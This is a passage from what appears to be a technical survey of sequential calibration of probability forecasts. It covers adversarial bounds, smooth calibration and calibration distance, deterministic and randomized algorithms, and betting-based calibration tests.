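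Since w is never larger than √S, √S grows by at most roughly 1/N per round, apart from a noise term of order √T over the whole run. Converting squares back to absolute values adds a factor of up to √(N+1), so in a long run the error per round is of order 1/√N. Foster and Hart also give a variant that uses the average miss, G(p)/n(p), in place of the running sum, and its error per round is at most 1/(2N) in the long run. No method can do better on this grid. If an event has a chance of 1/(2N) in every round, the two nearest grid values, 0 and 1/N, are both off by 1/(2N). With N of order T^(1/3), the bound in their proof again gives a total error of order T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor.

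The algorithm uses only its own past errors, not information about the weather, and Foster and Hart suggest calling this "backcasting". They add that calibration is so easy to achieve for yes-or-no events that the good calibration of forecasters such as FiveThirtyEight should not be surprising. They don't claim that these forecasters hedge on purpose.

### A few rounds against the opponent

The opponent from the previous section plays 1 when the forecast is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Under the simultaneous protocol it can't see the forecast, so suppose it applies the same rule to the lottery's average instead. The grid is 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1, and the Forecaster uses the running sums.

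At first every sum is zero, so the Forecaster announces each value once, in order, without randomizing. The opponent contradicts all six forecasts. This leaves surpluses of 1, 0.8 and 0.6 at the values 0, 0.2 and 0.4, and shortfalls of 0.6, 0.8 and 1 at 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The calibration error is 4.8. From round 7 the Forecaster randomizes between 0.4 and 0.6, and one possible run continues like this:

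| Round | Chance of announcing 0.4 | Average of lottery | Outcome | Number drawn | G(0.4) | G(0.6) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −1.2 | 5.4 |
| 8 | 2/3 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.2 | −1.2 | 6.0 |
| 9 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −1.2 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 3/5 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 5.2 |

The draw goes badly for the Forecaster in rounds 7 and 8 and well in rounds 9 and 10. Over the four rounds the error grows by 0.4, or 0.1 per round, which is also its long-run rate. The opponent ends up playing 1 about half the time, so forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6 both miss by 0.1. V'yugin's lower bound for forecasts 0.2 apart is 0.05 per round on one side of 0.5, which equals the rate on each side here.

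If the opponent saw the randomly drawn forecast before choosing the outcome, it would choose 1 after every forecast of 0.4 and 0 after every forecast of 0.6. Each of these rounds would add 0.6 to the error.

With a grid of 101 equal steps instead of 5, the long-run rate against this opponent falls to about 0.005 per round. The Forecaster then randomizes between roughly 0.495 and 0.505, which hardly matters to anyone who uses the forecast. Dean Foster made this point in 1999 about an earlier algorithm of the same kind, in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*. The randomization, he wrote, "only hides the last digit of the forecast". Nature must still be unable to predict that digit. (Whether a language model can make such a draw by itself is a separate question, for the section on worst-case guarantees.)

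### Why T^(2/3) was hard to improve or to prove optimal

A total error of T^(2/3) is small enough for the error per round to approach zero as T grows, but for two decades nobody knew whether it was the best possible. The only known lower bound came from fair coin tosses. A Forecaster does best against them by saying 0.5 every time, and the number of heads then differs from T/2 by about 0.4√T on average, or about 400 in a million tosses.

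Raising the probability of an event in steps does not let Nature force a calibration error of order T^(2/3) over T rounds. *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (Qiao and Valiant, 2020) considers a Nature that divides a million rounds into 100 equal stretches and raises the chance of the event from 1% in the first stretch to 100% in the last. A Forecaster that rounds the true probability to the nearest percent accumulates noise separately at 100 forecast values, and its total error is of order T^(2/3). But a Forecaster that predicts 50.5% in every round accumulates noise at only one value, and its error at the end is of order √T.

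Forecasters can also repair old errors by announcing numbers they know are wrong. Suppose a Forecaster has said 0.5 during a long run of coin tosses and now has a shortfall there, meaning the event happened less often than forecast. If the event is certain to happen in the following rounds, the Forecaster can keep saying 0.5 until the shortfall is gone, then switch to 1. A Forecaster can reduce its error even without knowing the next outcome. If it has a shortfall at 0.3 and a surplus at 0.7, each of at least 1, announcing one of the two at random with equal chances lowers its expected error by 0.2, whatever the outcome.

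Qiao and Valiant found two ways for Nature to counter these tactics. The first, early stopping, works against a Forecaster who always says 50.5%. After a quarter of the rounds, this Forecaster has a large shortfall because the event has been rare so far. Nature can then abandon its plan and play 0 for the rest of the game, which keeps the shortfall from shrinking. In general, once the error reaches some level B, either the surpluses or the shortfalls make up at least half of it, and Nature can preserve that half by playing only 1s or only 0s from then on. So Nature only needs to make the error large at some point during the game.

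The second is sidestepping. Nature tosses fair coins for a while, then checks the error at 0.5. If the event happened more than half the time when the forecast was 0.5, Nature raises its chance to 3/4, and otherwise lowers it to 1/4. In the first case, forecasting 0.5 again would increase the error, so the Forecaster has to switch to other values and leave the error uncorrected. Nature then repeats the process around the new value. But each step halves the range of probabilities still available. After about log₂ T steps the range is narrower than 1/T, and the Forecaster can announce one number for the rest of the game with almost no additional error. Used alone, sidestepping therefore forces an error of at most about √(T log T), hardly more than coin tosses do. Qiao and Valiant's construction lets the Forecaster repair some errors but protects a substantial share of the others from repair,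 which forces an expected error of order T^0.528.

### The sign-preservation game

Qiao and Valiant found this construction by reducing forecasting to a board game without probabilities. Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024) changed the rules slightly in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* and showed that the new game determines whether anyone can improve on $T^{2/3}$.

The board is a row of n empty cells. In each round,

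1. the pointer, who plays Nature's part, chooses an empty cell or ends the game;
2. the labeler, who plays the Forecaster's part, may remove any minus signs to the left of that cell and any plus signs to its right;
3. the labeler puts a plus or a minus in the chosen cell.

The pointer tries to end the game with many signs on the board, and the labeler tries to prevent this. In Qiao and Valiant's original game, the pointer could use each cell only once. Dagan and colleagues let the pointer reuse cells that have become empty.

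Each cell stands for a narrow range of probabilities, and the pointer's choice stands for Nature setting the chance of the event within that range for a while. A plus is a leftover surplus of events over the forecast, and a minus is a leftover shortfall. The removal rule describes which errors the Forecaster can repair. While the event has a 50% chance, the Forecaster can repair a shortfall at 0.3 but not a surplus, because the event happens more often than a forecast of 0.3 implies. If the labeler removes every sign it can, the remaining signs are all pluses to the left of the latest cell and all minuses to the right. The first six rounds of the example above left the same pattern, with surpluses at the low forecasts and shortfalls at the high ones.

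On a board of seven cells, a sidestepping pointer starts in the middle, at cell 4. If the labeler writes a plus there, the pointer moves right to cell 6, which keeps the plus safe. If the labeler then writes a minus, the pointer moves back to cell 5, between the two signs. The labeler writes a third sign there and all three survive, but the pointer has no more safe moves. On a board of a million cells, this strategy preserves only about 20 signs.

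Dagan and colleagues proved that if the pointer could always save a fixed share of n signs in n rounds, Nature could force an error of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. They also proved that if the labeler can keep the number of surviving signs to order n^(1−ε) for some ε > 0, a Forecaster can achieve an error of order T^(2/3−ε/18). They then showed that the labeler can do this.

The labeler divides the board into two halves, treats each half as a smaller game of the same kind, and divides again. If the pointer keeps moving between the halves, each move to the right half removes minuses on the left, and each move to the left half removes pluses on the right. The difficult case is when the pointer finishes with the left half before moving to the right. The first move to the right then removes all the minuses on the left but none of the pluses, so the labeler favours minuses from then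 on. This leaves fewer pluses on the right, and the minuses already removed offset the extra minuses. In every case the labeler saves a constant factor each time the board doubles in size, and these savings compound into a smaller exponent.

The resulting Forecaster starts from the true probability q_t, as in Hart's proof, but instead of always rounding to the nearest value, it first looks for an old error that it can reduce. If there is none, it rounds down where the labeler has written a plus and up where the labeler has written a minus. Many rounding errors later cancel, so the Forecaster can use a coarser grid, which accumulates less noise. The minimax theorem then removes the need to know q_t.

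Dagan and colleagues gave no value for ε. Dai and Fishelson, in a preprint dated 7 October 2026, simplified the labeler's strategy enough to search for good parameters by computer, and obtained ε ≈ 0.0343. They also tightened the step from the game to forecasting. Apart from constants and smaller terms, their bound replaces Hart's T/N + √(NT) with

$$\frac{T}{N^{1+\varepsilon}}+\sqrt{NT}$$

For a million rounds, the best N falls from 100 to about 90, and each term falls from 10,000 to about 9,500. In general, the error over T rounds is of order T^0.662942288. This exponent is the first explicit one below 2/3.

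Dagan and colleagues also raised the lower bound, to T^0.54389. Their Nature is oblivious, which makes the result stronger in another way, since Qiao and Valiant's had to react to the forecasts. The table puts the known rates side by side, with constants and logarithmic factors ignored:

| Source | Total calibration error | At T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin tosses | at least T^0.5 | 1,000 |
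| Qiao and Valiant | at least T^0.528 | 1,470 |
| Dagan and colleagues | at least T^0.54389 | 1,830 |
| Dai and Fishelson (preprint) | at most T^0.662942288 | 9,500 |
| Dagan and colleagues | at most T^(2/3−c), for an unspecified c > 0 | not known |
| Hart | at most T^(2/3) | 10,000 |

The last column only illustrates the exponents. The constants could easily outweigh a difference of 5% at this length. The lower bounds are more informative in practice, because a Forecaster facing independent draws from a fixed distribution can keep its error to about √T. Calibration against an opponent is therefore strictly harder than calibration on ordinary repeated data, however clever the method. The true exponent lies somewhere between 0.544 and 0.663. (These rates are for the ordinary calibration error, and the smooth versions in the next section have different ones.)

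### Faster methods, and easier sequences

The improved upper bounds rely on the minimax theorem, so they prove that a method exists without providing one. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026, preprint) gives an algorithm. In each round it substitutes an estimate for the unknown probability q_t and passes it to the Forecaster of Dagan and colleagues. A second layer tracks the accumulated difference between estimates and outcomes for each announced value, and chooses new estimates that reduce it. This works because the Forecaster uses few distinct values, so there are few differences to control. The error is of the same order as before, apart from a logarithmic factor.

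The running time is of order T^(7/2) log T. This is polynomial, unlike the time needed to solve Hart's game directly, but it still means about 3 × 10^11 steps for 1,000 rounds and 2 × 10^22 for a million. The two-point algorithm is a better choice in practice because it only needs to search the grid in each round.

Most sequences don't come from an opponent, and on these a worst-case method may have an error of T^(2/3) when √T was possible. Forecasting the average of past outcomes, updated at longer and longer intervals, has an error of about √T on independent draws but fails completely against an opponent. Two preprints from 2026 describe methods that do well in both situations and don't require knowing in advance which one applies.

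Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments*, measure how far a sequence is from independent draws in two ways. Let q_t again be the chance of the event in round t. The first measure, C, is the total distance of the q_t from whichever single value fits them best. The second, W, is the number of stretches within which q_t stays constant. Up to logarithmic factors, their error is at most

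$$\min\left\{\sqrt{T}+(TC)^{1/3},\ \sqrt{WT}\right\}$$

Suppose there are a million rounds. If the chance never changes, the bound is about 1,000. If the chance is 20% in the first half and 80% in the second, C is 300,000 and the first expression is about 7,700. W is 2, however, so the second expression is about 1,400. If the chance changes in every round but stays within 0.001 of 30%, the second expression is too large to be useful, but C is at most 1,000 and the bound is about 2,000. When C is as large as T, the first expression is again of order T^(2/3).

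*Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same bounds for ordinary calibration by changing the grid during the game. Each group first proved one of the two expressions and adopted the other's after they compared papers. The Forecaster starts with a single bin covering 0 to 1 and, each round, announces the midpoint of a bin. It splits a bin of width w after using it about 1/w² times, again ignoring a logarithmic factor. A bin of width 0.1 therefore splits after about 100 uses, when the possible rounding error (100 × 0.1) equals the typical noise (√100) and a finer grid begins to help. If the event has a steady 30% chance, the Forecaster soon stops using bins far from 30%, so they never split, and the noise stays concentrated in a few bins. An opponent can force splits across the whole range, which raises the error to T^(2/3).

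The same algorithm handles multicalibration, which requires calibration within each of many overlapping groups of rounds. Huang and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Collina and colleagues that T^(2/3) is the best possible worst-case rate for multicalibration, so the gains from the sign-preservation game don't apply there.

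## Deterministic guarantees under weaker definitions of calibration

The opponent that defeats every deterministic Forecaster makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Suppose a Forecaster responds with 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days. Odd days are then dry and even days are wet, so it rains on half the days and every forecast is within 0.01 percentage points of 50%. Most people would call these forecasts well calibrated, yet their calibration error is slightly more than 0.5 per round. Foster and Hart (2018) give this example in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* and call the usual score "overly fastidious". They prove that a deterministic Forecaster can guarantee calibration against any opponent if the score pools nearly equal forecasts.

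### Why the impossibility depends on sharp boundaries

Ordinary calibration error is discontinuous, since tiny changes to a constant forecast of 1/2 can raise it from zero to about T/2. The proof that no deterministic method can guarantee low error relies on this discontinuity, because it counts the errors at forecasts of 0.4999 and 0.5001 as separate positive amounts. If those errors could cancel, the opponent could cause almost no calibration error.

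Foster and Hart also give an example with more typical numbers. A forecaster says 30.01% on 200 days, of which 10 are rainy, and 29.99% on another 100 days, of which 80 are rainy. The gap is about 50 days at each value, so the calibration error is 100.03 over 300 days. Yet the forecasts were all roughly 30%, and it rained on 90 of the 300 days, exactly 30%.

Sorting forecasts into fixed bins doesn't solve the problem, because an opponent who knows the bins can switch outcomes at a bin edge instead of at 0.5. If that edge is 0.45, the error is still at least 0.45 per round. Forecasts have to be pooled gradually, so that there are no edges.

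### Weak calibration, smooth calibration and calibration distance

Kakade and Foster, in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, replaced bins with weights. A test function w gives every possible forecast a weight between 0 and 1, and the error on that test is

$$\mu_T(w)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}w(p_t)\,(x_t-p_t)$$

A calibration test can multiply each day's difference between outcome and forecast by a weight w that depends on the forecast, then average the results over all days to get the calibration error. If w is 1 for forecasts within 0.01 of 0.3 and 0 for all others, this tests calibration on the days when the forecast was about 30%. Weak calibration requires the error to approach zero on every sequence of outcomes, but only for weights that are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the weight changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the forecast and so can't jump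 from 0 to 1. Kakade and Foster proved that a deterministic forecasting rule can achieve weak calibration.

The smooth calibration error condenses all such tests into one number. With G(p) again standing for the surplus or shortfall at the forecast p, it is

$$\mathrm{smCE}(T)=\sup_{f}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}f(p_t)\,(x_t-p_t)=\sup_{f}\ \sum_{p}f(p)\,G(p)$$

where f ranges over the 1-Lipschitz functions with values between −1 and 1. A 1-Lipschitz function never changes by more than its argument does. Without that restriction, the best choice of f would be 1 at every surplus and −1 at every shortfall, and the formula would give the ordinary calibration error. In the example with 300 days, f can differ by at most 0.0002 between the two forecasts. The surplus and the shortfall therefore cancel almost completely, and the smooth calibration error is 0.02 instead of 100.03.

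Foster and Hart define their own score slightly differently. For each round, they compare a weighted average of all outcomes with that of all forecasts, giving less weight to rounds whose forecasts were further from that round's forecast. They show that this kind of smooth calibration is essentially equivalent to weak calibration.

Calibration distance measures how much someone would have to change the forecasts, in hindsight, to make them perfectly calibrated:

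$$\mathrm{CalDist}(T)=\min_{q}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}|p_t-q_t|$$

The minimum is over all sequences q with zero calibration error on the outcomes that occurred. In the example, moving all 300 forecasts to exactly 30% gives zero error, so the distance is at most 300 × 0.0001 = 0.03.

The calibration distance is never larger than the ordinary calibration error. Replacing every forecast p with f(p), the frequency with which the event happened when the forecast was p, makes the forecasts perfectly calibrated. This moves each of the n(p) forecasts at p by |p − f(p)|, and these movements add up to the calibration error.

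Qiao and Zheng (2024), in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction*, connect the distance to the smooth error. They use a relaxed distance in which a single forecast may be split among several new values, and cite a 2023 result by Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues that it always lies between half and twice the smooth calibration error. They prove that splitting forecasts reduces the distance by at most an amount of order √T. Together these results give

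$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{smCE}\ \le\ \mathrm{CalDist}\ \le\ 2\,\mathrm{smCE}+O(\sqrt T)$$

The two measures can therefore differ considerably when both are far below √T, but a guarantee of order √T for one implies a guarantee of the same order for the other.

### Laplace's rule under the new measure

Against the opponent that contradicts every forecast, Laplace's rule forecast 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on, while the outcomes alternated between 0 and 1. After an even number of rounds, half the outcomes are 1s, so a constant forecast of 1/2 is perfectly calibrated. The distance from the rule's forecasts to that constant is

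$$\frac16+\frac1{10}+\frac1{14}+\cdots$$

with one term for every two rounds. This sum grows only logarithmically. After 1,000 rounds it is about 1.5, while the ordinary calibration error is about 501.5. After a million rounds it is still only about 3.3.

Laplace's rule can still fail under the weaker definition, so a guarantee for every sequence needs a method that corrects its past errors. Suppose 500 dry days are followed by 500 rainy ones. The rule's forecasts fall to near zero during the dry days, then rise too slowly, reaching only about 50% by the end. The forecasts add up to about 159 rainy days, but 500 occurred. Perfectly calibrated forecasts would add up to 500, so these would have to change by at least 341 in total, or 0.34 per day.

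### Forecasts that may leak

If a deterministic method's guarantee holds for every sequence of outcomes, it still holds when the forecasts are published in advance, because an opponent could already compute them. Foster and Hart (2018) prove that such a method exists for any tolerance ε and any limit on how sharply the weights may vary. After enough rounds, its smoothed score stays below ε per round, whatever the opponent does. The method can also use a finite grid of forecasts and base each one on only a fixed number of recent rounds.

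Under these weaker definitions, a Forecaster facing two possible outcomes does not need to randomize. The two-point algorithm in the previous section randomizes because one grid value has a surplus, the next has a shortfall, and there is no value between them. Suppose the Forecaster instead adds up past misses with weights that decline gradually with distance from a candidate forecast p. This weighted sum varies continuously with p, so it is zero somewhere between a surplus and a shortfall. If the Forecaster announces the p where the sum is zero, neither outcome can push an existing error further in its own direction. (If the sum never changes sign, announcing 0 or 1 works.) Defensive forecasting, which the next section explains, uses the same idea.

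Foster and Hart explain in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* that deterministic methods of this kind generally rely on a fixed-point theorem, whereas randomized methods for ordinary calibration rely on the minimax theorem. The link to fixed points is clearest when the outcome depends on the forecast. Suppose the chance that a supplier delivers late is 60% after a published forecast of zero, and falls linearly to 10% after a forecast of 100%. After a forecast of p, the chance of a late delivery is 0.6 − 0.5p. This equals p only at the fixed point, 40%. A forecaster who kept saying 70% would see late deliveries only 25% of the time. To be smoothly calibrated, the forecaster must forecast close to 40% in most rounds.

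Oakes used a discontinuous function to show that deterministic forecasts cannot be guaranteed to be calibrated. If the chance of the event jumps as the forecast crosses 50%, no forecast equals the chance it leads to. But the errors of forecasts just below and just above 50% can still cancel out, so the forecasts can be calibrated under a smooth measure.

### The Almost-One-Step-Ahead algorithm

Qiao and Zheng proved that a Forecaster can keep its expected calibration distance to order √T against any opponent. Their method requires solving a game whose size is doubly exponential in T, so nobody could run it, and they asked for an explicit deterministic method. *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining $2\sqrt{T}+1$ Distance to Calibration* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) gives one simple enough to run by hand.

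The Forecaster keeps accounts for an imaginary forecaster with a small unfair advantage. In each round the imaginary forecaster commits to two neighbouring grid values and, after seeing the outcome, picks the one closer to it. The real Forecaster can't do this, but it can stay within one grid step of whatever the imaginary one picks. With a grid of 0, 1/m, 2/m, …, 1 and a running sum of outcome minus forecast for every grid value, each round goes as follows:

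1. Find two neighbours a < b such that the sum at a is zero or a surplus and the sum at b is zero or a shortfall.
2. Announce a. (Announcing b would work equally well.)
3. When the outcome is known, enter it in the accounts as if the forecast had been b when the event happened, and a when it did not.

The table shows the method against the usual opponent, who sees the forecast and contradicts it. The grid is 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1. When several pairs qualify, the Forecaster takes the one nearest the middle, or the higher one if two are equally near.

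| Round | Pair | Announced | Outcome | Imaginary forecast | Running sum at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

After five rounds the accounts return to their starting values, and the pattern repeats. The event happened in three of the five rounds, so the imaginary forecast of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated. The announced forecasts differ from it by 0.2 in three rounds, so the calibration distance is at most 0.6, or 0.12 per round. Their ordinary calibration error is 3, or 0.6 per round, because the opponent contradicted all of them. A finer grid reduces the distance but can't bring the ordinary error below one half per round.

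The proof that the method works against every opponent has three steps.

First, no running sum in the accounts ever exceeds 1 in absolute value. The imaginary forecaster uses b only when the event happens, which adds 1 − b to a sum that was zero or negative. It uses a only when the event doesn't happen, which subtracts a from a sum that was zero or positive. Each change is at most 1, so the sum can't pass zero by more than 1. There are m + 1 grid values, so the imaginary forecaster's calibration error is at most m + 1, however long the game lasts.

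Second, calibration distance never exceeds calibration error, so some perfectly calibrated sequence lies within m + 1 of the imaginary forecasts.

Third, the announced forecast is never more than 1/m away from the imaginary one, which adds at most T/m over the whole game. Therefore

$$\mathrm{CalDist}(T)\ \le\ \frac{T}{m}+m+1$$

Choosing m = √T gives a bound of 2√T + 1. For 10,000 rounds, the grid has steps of 0.01 and the distance is at most 201, or about 0.02 per round. For a million rounds, it is at most 2,001, or about 0.002 per round. The method uses no randomness, so the bound holds for every sequence of outcomes, not just on average.

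### Can any method do better than √T?

Even fair coin tosses force an ordinary calibration error of order √T. Qiao and Zheng proved that a Forecaster facing the same tosses can keep its expected calibration distance to order (log T)^(3/2).

A Forecaster who knows that a coin is fair can get a lower smooth calibration error by deliberately stating slightly wrong probabilities. Suppose there are 10,000 tosses and the Forecaster says 0.5 for the first 5,000. The number of heads will typically differ from its expected value by about 35. If there are 35 too many, the Forecaster can say 0.514 for the next 2,500 tosses, which creates an expected shortfall of 35. Ordinary calibration error would count both amounts in full. In the smooth error they mostly cancel, because the weights a 1-Lipschitz test gives to 0.5 and 0.514 can differ by only 0.014, so together they contribute about 35 × 0.014, or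 0.5. The 2,500 tosses bring a new chance deviation of about 25, which the Forecaster can offset over the next 1,250 tosses, adding a similar amount to the error, and so on. After a dozen or so such phases, the smooth error is a few units, compared with about 40 for a Forecaster who says 0.5 throughout.

To prevent this, Qiao and Zheng let the opponent stop tossing coins as soon as the calibration distance is large, and play only 1s or only 0s from then on. This forces a distance of order T^(1/3), which is about 22 for 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants. A rough calculation explains the exponent. To keep its surplus or shortfall below B at all times, the Forecaster needs forecasts that are off by about 1/B. Each round adds the square of that bias to the error measured by a smooth test, for a total of T/B² over T rounds. The larger of B and T/B² is smallest when the two are equal, which happens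 when B is T^(1/3).

Ji and Gu closed the gap between T^(1/3) and √T with an opponent who makes such corrections more expensive. Let S be the sum of all outcomes minus all forecasts so far, and let r = √T/3. As long as S stays between −r and r, the event happens with chance

$$q=\frac12+\frac{S}{4r}$$

Once S reaches either limit, the opponent repeats whichever outcome prevents S from shrinking, and the Forecaster ends with an error of at least r.

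For 10,000 rounds, r is about 33. If S is 20, the event has happened 20 more times than the forecasts implied, and its chance in the next round is 0.65. To reduce this surplus, the Forecaster must forecast more than 0.65, for example 0.68. If S is −20, the chance is 0.35 and the Forecaster must forecast less than that, for example 0.32. Its corrections therefore make high forecasts too high and low forecasts too low. These errors can't cancel under a smooth measure, because 0.68 and 0.32 are far apart.

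The test function f(p) = 1/2 − p detects this pattern. Its expected score in a round is (1/2 − p)(q − p). With a fair coin and a forecast of 0.53, the score is 0.0009. With a chance of 0.65 and a forecast of 0.68, the same size of correction gives a score of 0.0054, six times as much. Over the whole game, the Forecaster either lets S reach r or incurs a total penalty of order T/r by keeping S below r. Since r is of order √T, so is T/r. The exact bound is 9√T/155 for the smooth calibration error and half that for the calibration distance.

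Ji and Gu's opponent can also be oblivious, fixing all the outcomes in advance by simulating the game against the Forecaster's average forecast. This works because randomizing around an average can't lower the score on the tests used in the proof. Randomizing therefore can't improve on the √T rate, which a deterministic Forecaster already achieves.

Ji and Gu's paper is a preprint. They state that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, partially developed the proof ideas under their guidance. They reorganized the proof, checked the details and take responsibility for it. The main argument is about two pages of elementary calculation, which other researchers can easily check. The proof determines the rate but not the constant. For 10,000 rounds, the lower bound on calibration distance is about 2.9 and the upper bound is 201.

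### Rounding at random and forecasting intervals

For users who want ordinary calibration from a public forecast, Kakade and Foster propose publishing a deterministic, weakly calibrated forecast that each user rounds at random in private. If the public forecast is 0.8606, a user who wants two decimal places rounds it to 0.87 with probability 0.06 and to 0.86 otherwise. The probability of rounding to 0.87 rises gradually as the public forecast approaches 0.87 and falls gradually beyond it, so it is one of the Lipschitz weights that weak calibration covers. The differences between outcomes and forecasts at 0.87 therefore nearly average out, apart from the error that rounding adds. In the long run, the user's calibration error is smaller than the spacing between rounded values, here 0.01, with probability approaching one.

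An opponent may see the public forecast and know how the user rounds, as long as it can't see the rounded number before choosing the outcome. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) notes that rounding to a grid with T^(1/3) steps gives a total calibration error of order T^(2/3), the same as Hart's bound.

The remaining error depends on how fine the grid is. V'yugin's lower bound of Δ/4 for forecasts at least Δ apart applies here too, and his proof shows where the error comes from. Suppose the user rounds to 0.49 or 0.51 with equal chances. The outcome minus the forecast is always 0.02 higher at 0.49 than at 0.51. The surplus at 0.49 and the shortfall at 0.51 therefore can't both stay at zero, and at least one keeps growing. *On Calibration Error of Randomized Forecasting Algorithms* (V'yugin, 2007) gives a related limit for rounding to a precision of δ. An algorithm combined with coin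 tosses can generate sequences on which, with probability close to one, the error is not much smaller than δ. Users would have to keep adding decimal places to make the error vanish.

*Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) instead changes what the Forecaster announces. The Forecaster may give a short interval, such as 25% to 35%, which Nature sees before choosing the outcome. If the event happens, the round counts as a forecast of 35%, and if it doesn't, as a forecast of 25%. This gives the real Forecaster the advantage that the imaginary one had in Almost-One-Step-Ahead, and Arunachaleswaran and colleagues note that the two analyses are closely related.

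Gupta and Ramdas allow a tolerance ε, half the length of the longest permitted interval. With m = 1/(2ε) grid values, their deterministic method keeps the error per round below ε + m/T. For ε = 0.05 and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 0.051. They also prove that a Forecaster who randomizes between single numbers can't guarantee an excess over ε that shrinks faster than 1/√T. They suspect that no method for intervals can improve on 1/T, but this is unknown.

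The improvement comes as much from the scoring rule as from the forecasts, because the rule scores each round using whichever endpoint of the interval favors the Forecaster. If intervals could be any length, the Forecaster could announce 0% to 100% every round and have no error. Gupta and Ramdas consider a short interval almost as useful to a layperson as a single number, which seems reasonable for an interval of two percentage points but less so for one of ten.

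### What users lose when they act on a threshold

Foster and Hart argue that decision makers lose little by accepting the weaker definition. When a forecast is near the probability at which a traveller is undecided about taking an umbrella, both choices have almost the same expected loss, so it hardly matters which side of the threshold the forecast falls on. This holds if the small differences between forecasts are unrelated to the outcome, but it can fail badly if somebody who influences the outcome reacts to them.

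Suppose a customer orders backup stock whenever the forecast chance of a late delivery is at least 50%, and that unnecessary backup and a late delivery without backup each cost 1. The forecasts alternate between 49.99% and 50.01%. The supplier sees them and works extra hours only when the forecast is at least 50%. Deliveries are then late whenever the customer has no backup and on time whenever it does, so the customer loses 1 on every order. Always ordering backup would have cost it an average of 0.5 per order. The smooth calibration error of these forecasts is only about 0.00005 per order.

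*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasts for users whose loss functions the Forecaster doesn't know. It measures how much more such a user loses than if they had taken the single best action throughout. The paper notes that no deterministic Forecaster can keep this extra loss low for every threshold, because an opponent can always choose the outcome based on which side of 0.5 the forecast falls.

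The customer can protect itself by responding gradually. Suppose it orders backup with a probability that rises from 0 at a forecast of 45% to 1 at a forecast of 55%. It then orders backup 49.9% of the time at a forecast of 49.99%, and 50.1% of the time at 50.01%. Its expected loss falls from 1 to 0.501 per order, almost the same as if it always ordered backup. This works only if the supplier doesn't know the result of the customer's draw when it decides how hard to work.

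The smaller the smooth calibration error, the more steeply the customer's response can change with the forecast. The customer's probability of ordering backup rises from 0 to 1 as the forecast rises by 0.1. This response is a test function with a slope of 10, so its guarantee is ten times weaker than for a 1-Lipschitz test. A wider range would strengthen the guarantee, but the customer would then leave the decision partly to chance at forecasts that should settle it, such as 35% or 65%. A customer with a fixed cutoff gets no guarantee from smooth calibration when the supplier can see the forecast. That customer needs ordinary calibration, which requires a random draw that the supplier can't see.

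## Calibration tests as bets, and what passing them shows

The customer who orders backup stock at a fixed cutoff loses money because the supplier can exploit the forecasts the customer acts on. The same idea gives a way to test forecasts. An imaginary bettor, the Skeptic, bets against the Forecaster at the odds the Forecaster states. The more money the Skeptic makes, the worse the forecasts fit the outcomes.

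### Betting at the stated odds

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, start the Skeptic with a capital of 1. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The Forecaster announces p.
2. The Skeptic chooses a stake S(p), which may be positive or negative.
3. Nature fixes the outcome x, and the Skeptic gains S(p)·(x − p).

The forecast is like the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. The Skeptic's stake is the number of tickets it buys, and a negative stake means it sells them. At a forecast of 0.3, a stake of 2 gains 1.4 if the event happens and loses 0.6 if it doesn't. The Skeptic may never stake so much that its capital could fall below zero. Without this limit, it could recover any loss by borrowing money and making a larger bet.

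A simple way to choose the stake is to bet as if the event had some other probability q. Henzi, Puke and Dimitriadis (2023), in *A Safe Hosmer-Lemeshow Test*, use bets of this kind. If K is the current capital, the stake is

$$S(p)=K\cdot\frac{q-p}{p(1-p)}$$

This multiplies the capital by q/p if the event happens and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it doesn't.

Suppose a language model says 0.3 in every round, and the Skeptic bets as if the chance were 0.5. The Skeptic's capital is multiplied by 5/3 when the event happens and by 5/7 when it doesn't. If the event really has a 30% chance, the expected factor is 0.3 × 5/3 + 0.7 × 5/7 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the event happens in half the rounds, the capital is multiplied by 25/21, or about 1.19, every two rounds on average.

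| Rounds | Capital if half the events happen | Capital if 30% happen |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 5.7 | 0.19 |
| 30 | 13.7 | 0.08 |
| 40 | 32.7 | 0.04 |

With half the events happening, the capital passes 20 after about 35 rounds.

### Why a capital of 20 is enough

An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. The hypothesis here is that each event has its stated probability, given everything that came before. If it is true, every bet is fair, so the Skeptic's capital has an expected value of 1 after every round and is therefore an e-value.

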